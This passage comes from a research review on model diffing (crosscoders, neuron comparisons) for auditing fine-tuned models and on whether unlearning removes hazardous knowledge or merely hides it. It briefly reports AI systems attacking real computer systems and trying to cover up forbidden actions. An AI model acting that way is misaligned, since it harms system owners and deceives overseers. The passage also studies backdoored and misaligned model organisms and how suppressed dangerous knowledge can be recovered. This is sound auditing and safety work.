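In decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each model. The penalty adds up the lengths of the directions, so it is the same for two separate features as for one shared feature, and nothing pushes training towards the shared one.

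One correction, BatchTopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest feature activities, up to an average of K per input. Training no longer penalises long directions, which removes the cause of shrinkage. Splitting a concept into two features uses two of the K places instead of one, so training favours a single shared feature.

But the fixed number of places can make a crosscoder miss real changes. Narrow fine-tuning often makes changes that are small and rarely active, so they reduce the reconstruction error very little, and common features take nearly all the places. Kassem and colleagues designed the Delta-Crosscoder, published in March 2026, to prevent this. They reserve 20% of the features for what the models share and make the others account for the difference between the models:

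extra loss = ‖(b − a) − Σ f_i (d_i^ft − d_i^base)‖²

where the sum leaves out the shared features. They also train the crosscoder partly on answers from both models to 200,000 random prompts, because a change in behaviour is more likely to show up in text that the models wrote themselves.

Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten model organisms of the four kinds Minder and colleagues had used. For each one, they took the three features that R ranked as most specific to one model, steered with each, and read the texts on which it was most active. The Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten models. An earlier crosscoder that also reserved shared features but lacked the extra loss succeeded on six, and plain BatchTopK versions succeeded on four or five.

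The earlier methods missed changes that were there, so their failures were false negatives, although Kassem and colleagues call them false positives. Kassem and colleagues did test for false positives by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. Every R value stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the crosscoder found no difference between them. But identical models produce identical activations on the same text, so there was no difference to misinterpret. Comparing two models trained on the same ordinary data in different orders would be a harder test, because they would differ in many small ways that don't matter.

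By default, the crosscoder's training text also included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor wouldn't have, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out didn't change the results qualitatively. When a language model graded the clues, the Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the activation differences on false facts and bad advice, and worse on the cat-loving model.

Some of the features also worked in the original models. Steering with one from a misaligned model made the original model misaligned too, and Kassem and colleagues conclude that the ability was already present but inactive. This fits the persona explanation of emergent misalignment. But steering with the cake feature made the original model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before. The feature probably added a false belief learned during fine-tuning rather than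 activating one the original model already held. So successfully steering the original model can't show that fine-tuning only redirected what was already there.

### Learned features or neurons

Crosscoders compare features that a second network has learned, but researchers could also compare the models' own neurons. They had mostly given up on this because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions.

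*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains how the two differ. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts along the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both neurons respond to both concepts, so they are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, so later layers can read each concept without interference, and there is no superposition. Adding a third concept would create superposition, because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. If they are 120° apart and one concept has strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. A model can tolerate this interference if the concepts rarely occur together.

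In both cases, the directions matter and the individual neurons are misleading, which is the main argument for learning features. Learning features has also produced useful results, such as the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o.

Its main weakness is that the learned features leave out a lot. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that when an SAE's reconstruction replaces a model's real activations at one layer, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was a rough extrapolation about the SAEs of the time. In model diffing, an apparent change can also come from the second network's training instead of from the models, as it does with shrinkage.

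Using neurons avoids that problem because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model. Circuits made of neurons may also be sparser than researchers assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE features.

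*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons are hard to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in the image model InceptionV1. In the best-known circuit, a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret.

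In preliminary work on the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. He estimates that about 90% of these outputs have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs where someone who had watched it develop would see one that had grown. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also change with how many weak activations one includes, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

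Prediction is a better test because it depends less on how people count concepts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That comparison is fairly easy, though. If a neuron responds to Colorado, a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Utah.

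In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of all neuron activations at once, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So the model seems to rely mostly on the strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. But as Bushnaq pointed out about SAEs, even a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute.

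### What neurons add, and whether fine-tuning reuses them

Two studies from the Anthropic Fellows Program, published in November 2026, looked at what a neuron adds to the running sum as well as what makes it fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that fires on texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds "John".

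In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure is only a partial answer to the case for superposition. An auditor who sees the "John" neuron fire still has to look at other neurons to tell whether the model is dealing with hacking or the Bible. The relevant meaning may depend on which neurons fire together, and a list of well-labelled neurons won't necessarily show which combinations the later layers use.

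In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the base model. The models included examples of emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger). They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The neurons also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

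This is further evidence that fine-tuning mostly redirects what a model already has, as Prakash and colleagues found for the attention heads that track objects in boxes. But existing neurons can also form a new circuit if fine-tuning changes how they connect, which Wang, Hu and colleagues argued happens for arithmetic. If we compare neurons one at a time, we could therefore find reuse everywhere and still miss a new mechanism. The models studied were also model organisms, so the result may not apply to ordinary post-training.

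Older evidence also counts against using neurons to explain models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image model, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Explanations based on neurons captured less of what the network did and were harder for people to understand. Cammarata's argument about early architectures might explain this result away, but someone would have to repeat the comparison on a modern language model to find out.

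Sceptics can also cite Li and Subramani's finding that the neurons a language model relies on for a task vary greatly from one example to the next. Even if people can interpret every neuron, an explanation that changes with each example isn't a very useful account of how a model does the task. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The dispute probably matters less for auditing than it seems to, because an auditor could use both learned features and neurons and put more trust in changes that appear in both. A learned feature can represent a concept spread over many neurons, while a neuron has an exact counterpart in the other model and can't be an artefact of a second network. To find out which works better, researchers could test both on the harder models that Szablewski and colleagues built, with the same auditor and the same number of prompts.

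### Why two laboratories changed their aims

Much of this research originally aimed to reverse-engineer a whole model by splitting it into parts that people understand and describing how those parts produce its behaviour. In December 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved away from this goal and now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. The team measures its progress on proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for a safety goal.

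One reason was that elaborate methods didn't always beat simple ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. Nanda therefore recommends starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new methods only if these fail. The diffing results partly support this advice, since subtracting activations and averaging them did about as well overall as training a Delta-Crosscoder.

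A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have known how their theories would change the world before working them out. The DeepMind team allows curiosity-driven research but recommends limiting its time and checking the results on a proxy task. This guards against years of work on a method that never helps anyone, but it could also end a project that needed longer to produce measurable results.

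Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026, for more urgent reasons. The team now focuses more on work that is likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led a model to act this way, and its written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

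Such an investigation only has to find the cause of one behaviour, not explain the whole model, and developers have the earlier checkpoints that model diffing requires. They mainly lack evidence that their tools work when the cause is spread across ordinary post-training data. The models that Szablewski and colleagues trained with the realistic recipe come closest to that situation, and the activation oracle identified those models' habits only about one time in nine.

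## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge or an ability from a model. Developers might use it to remove private data or knowledge that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Unlike an auditor, they know what the training was supposed to do and only need to find out whether it worked. This is hard because a model that stops giving an answer may have lost the knowledge or just stopped expressing it.

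### How developers train a model to forget

Most methods use a forget set of text on the unwanted subject and a retain set of other text. They then minimise

loss = L_forget + λ L_retain

The second term keeps the model close to its old behaviour on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of that term. The methods differ mainly in the first term.

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, reverses ordinary training. It raises −log p on the forget set, so the model finds that text less and less likely. Since −log p has no upper limit, the training never reaches a natural end and can wreck the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget text like a rejected answer in preference training. It multiplies the gradient-ascent step by

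2r^β / (1 + r^β)

where r is the text's current probability divided by its original one and β is a constant. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 1, it is down to 0.18 by the time the probability has fallen to a tenth. SimNPO is a variant that doesn't need the original model for comparison.

Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a meaningless direction and holds them steady on other text. TAR simulates someone retraining the model on the unwanted subject and adjusts the weights to make that retraining harder. Some researchers try to find and disable the neurons or directions that hold the knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) surveys these approaches and cites evidence that methods relying only on ordinary gradient training deactivate an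 ability without removing it.

### Why a score of 25% looks like success

Researchers usually test unlearning with *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Ordinary models do well on them. The four open models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored 78–86% on the biology questions and 65–77% on the chemistry ones.

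Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. If unlearning lowers a model's score to 25% without changing its scores on other tests, it seems to have removed only the dangerous knowledge. On the 1,987 cybersecurity questions, guessing would score between 23.1% and 26.9% about 95% of the time.

But to choose the right letter, the model has to know the fact, compare it with the options, and connect the best option to its letter. A failure at any of these steps can produce a score of 25%. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), for example, redirecting activations while a model ran lowered its score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell by less than a point. The model's weights didn't change, so they still contained everything it had known.

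The model scored 43.1% before unlearning. If it knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.431, which gives k ≈ 0.24. Because it knew only about a quarter of the answers, this is a fairly easy test of whether unlearning can hide knowledge, and even weaker evidence that it can remove it.

### Comparing the probabilities of whole answers

Shone and Dunlap, whose case for studying individual neurons came up in the previous section, also used a test that doesn't involve letters. They gave the model a question and compared the probabilities it assigned to the full text of each answer. For an answer made of tokens t₁ to t_n,

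p(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × p(t_n | question, t₁ … t_(n−1))

Take a harmless question: which port do secure websites normally use? The correct answer is 443. With invented numbers, a model might look like this after unlearning:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. 21 | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| B. 80 | 0.26 | 0.004 |
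| C. 443 | 0.23 | 0.020 |
| D. 25 | 0.24 | 0.001 |

The model picks A, so it fails the usual test, but it still assigns "443" five times the probability of any other answer. Before unlearning, the probability of "443" might have been 0.70, so the training has made the model much less likely to produce it but left it ranked first.

Shone and Dunlap ran this comparison on 23 public checkpoints of models that had undergone cybersecurity unlearning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 14 of them still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Some of the 23 had scored close to 25% on the usual test.

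This is good evidence that the usual test misses a lot of surviving knowledge, but the 14 is not an exact count of failures. A correct answer can rank first because it is short or sounds natural, so a model that never learned the subject would also get some questions right. Selecting questions that the model got right earlier probably makes this more common. A model without the knowledge therefore wouldn't necessarily score 25%, and someone would have to test one to find the right baseline. The other nine checkpoints don't show successful removal either. Experiments on the models' activations suggest that some methods left knowledge in place that neither test revealed.

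### Two ways to hide an answer

Shone and Dunlap found two main kinds of change inside these models. In the first, text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that disrupts later computation. They compare this to a backdoor whose trigger is the subject itself. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test produced this kind of change.

The second kind of method leaves more of the computation intact. The correct answer seems to form partway through the layers, and the model then suppresses it near the output. 凤凰网 lists gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR as methods that work this way. In both cases, training has changed what the model computes, so the model is not feigning ignorance.

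An earlier paper, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had already found the first kind of change. It described RMU as flooding a model's activations with junk whenever a hazardous subject came up. Removing the junk gave the model access to much of its old knowledge again, but not all of it. RMU may therefore also make a deeper change, although the knowledge that this experiment didn't recover could still be in the model.

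The second kind resembles the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found in small networks, where fine-tuning had added a small change on top of an intact ability. A simple neuron shows how an output can vanish while the information behind it survives. Suppose a neuron outputs

max(0, s − 5)

where s is 3 when a concept is present and 1 when it is absent. The output is zero both times, so later layers can't tell the difference, but s still separates the two cases perfectly. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studied this sort of suppression in a small network and found that a useful signal could survive below a neuron's threshold. In one setting, training the network only on its other outputs was enough to weaken the target signal, and strong probes could still detect what remained. The paper warns that language models may not behave in the same way.

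### What retraining showed in 2024

Even before these neuron studies, researchers suspected that unlearning hides knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by retraining models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asking about others. They chose facts that no one could work out from each other, such as different people's birthdays. If the model got the remaining facts right, it must still have had them after unlearning.

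According to 凤凰网, accuracy on the facts left out of retraining returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a summary of the work, reports that no technique came close to halving accuracy after retraining on any of the datasets, and describes the techniques as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that unlearning adds a single mechanism, called an inhibitor, that blocks the whole subject. This would explain why training on some birthdays brings back others, since the same inhibitor would block them all.

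Retraining can also make unlearning look worse than it was. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that some evaluations give the model so much new information that they may be teaching it the subject again. This objection applies less to Deeb and Roger, who tested facts absent from the retraining data. Even so, retraining might restore a general skill such as answering multiple-choice questions. The best control would be a model that never knew the facts and received the same retraining. If it still scored 25%, the recovered knowledge could not have come from the retraining data.

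Low recovery after retraining can also mislead, because the model may simply be broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much accuracy they regained on biology and cybersecurity. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points. Some others regained little, but their behaviour on ordinary text had collapsed, so their low recovery did not show that unlearning had worked. Others had hardly been changed by unlearning and had nothing to regain.

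### Methods that may remove more

*Mechanistic Unlearning* found that the robustness of unlearning depended greatly on which components researchers trained. It recommends targeting the components that look up facts rather than those chosen because they preserve the model's outputs. That fits the neuron evidence, since blocking an answer near the output leaves the earlier lookup untouched. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspect that existing methods also fall short because they overlook the embedding layer, which supplies each token's starting numbers. They propose a way to erase knowledge there too.

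*Leak@k* (2025) makes a stronger claim for NPO, that it effectively removes the knowledge. The paper added a fifth option to the WMDP biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the options. The original model chose the new option 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. But a model that had learned to refuse would also choose that option, and its first choice doesn't show how it ranks the other four. The NPO model also often produced gibberish, which suggests general damage.

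The strongest evidence that a model lacks certain knowledge is that it was never trained on it. Developers can filter the material out of the pretraining data. An August 2025 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes trying this with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering is expensive if trusted users need the knowledge, because the developer has to pretrain a second model.

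*An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible way around this problem, which Anthropic developed with the company AE Studio. The method adds a separate group of neurons, or module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model is pretrained on virology text, it can use everything it has learned to predict the text, but training updates only the virology module. The developer can later delete or keep each module, so one training run with four subjects gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

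Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as filtering did, and the ability was about as hard to restore by retraining. The researchers also tested unlearning after pretraining, which only suppressed the knowledge. Deleting a module matched filtering in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, all small by current standards. Because the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, it is unclear how much the method would affect someone's ability to do a real task.

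Filtering and modules also depend on separating dangerous knowledge from the rest, and some of it may be too closely tied to ordinary biology or programming. A small example is the neuron from the previous section that adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel writer. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested the effect of such overlap by changing only the model while keeping the data and algorithms fixed. With all three unlearning algorithms, models that kept the subjects more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. Even perfect filtering can't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplies in the prompt.

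### What would count as removal

A convincing test compares the unlearned model with one that never learned the facts but is otherwise as similar as possible. The two should behave alike on the forgotten subject. A low score alone doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, and a score far below chance suggests that some of it remains. A model that got 0% on questions with four options, where guessing would average 25%, would have to retain information about the answers to avoid them.

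Models that lack a fact tend to guess something plausible. When researchers disabled neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez, 凤凰网 reports. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested whether unlearning produces this kind of ignorance by comparing unlearned versions of GPT-2 and Qwen3 with matched models that had never learned the facts. The matched models gave the correct answers a mean log-probability of −9.0 on GPT-2, or about 1 in 8,000, and −11.4 on Qwen3. Every unlearned model gave them a far lower probability. If one picks a forgotten person at random from each model, the unlearned model gives the correct answer the higher probability only 10–17% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable.

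Part of this drop was general damage, because NPO also lowered the probability of answers about people whom no model had been taught about. But the forgotten answers fell by a further 8–32 units of log-probability, making them at least 3,000 times less likely. This extra drop identified every unlearned model, including some that linear probes did not flag. It shows that training changed how the model answers questions about those people, but not that the facts survived, since the model might have lowered the probability of every answer about them. Comparing the correct answer with wrong ones would help show whether the facts survived.

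The same comparison should also cover reworded questions and the retraining test, with controls for general damage to the model. Passing would show only that these methods found no difference between the unlearned model and a model that lacks the knowledge.

Suppression can still be worthwhile when users can't change the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine suppression with refusal training and input and output filters, and an answer that rarely appears is less useful to an attacker. But this protection has limits. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) found that reworded questions and strategic prompts gave different results from standard tests. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, so a low WMDP score is poor evidence that the model is safe to release.
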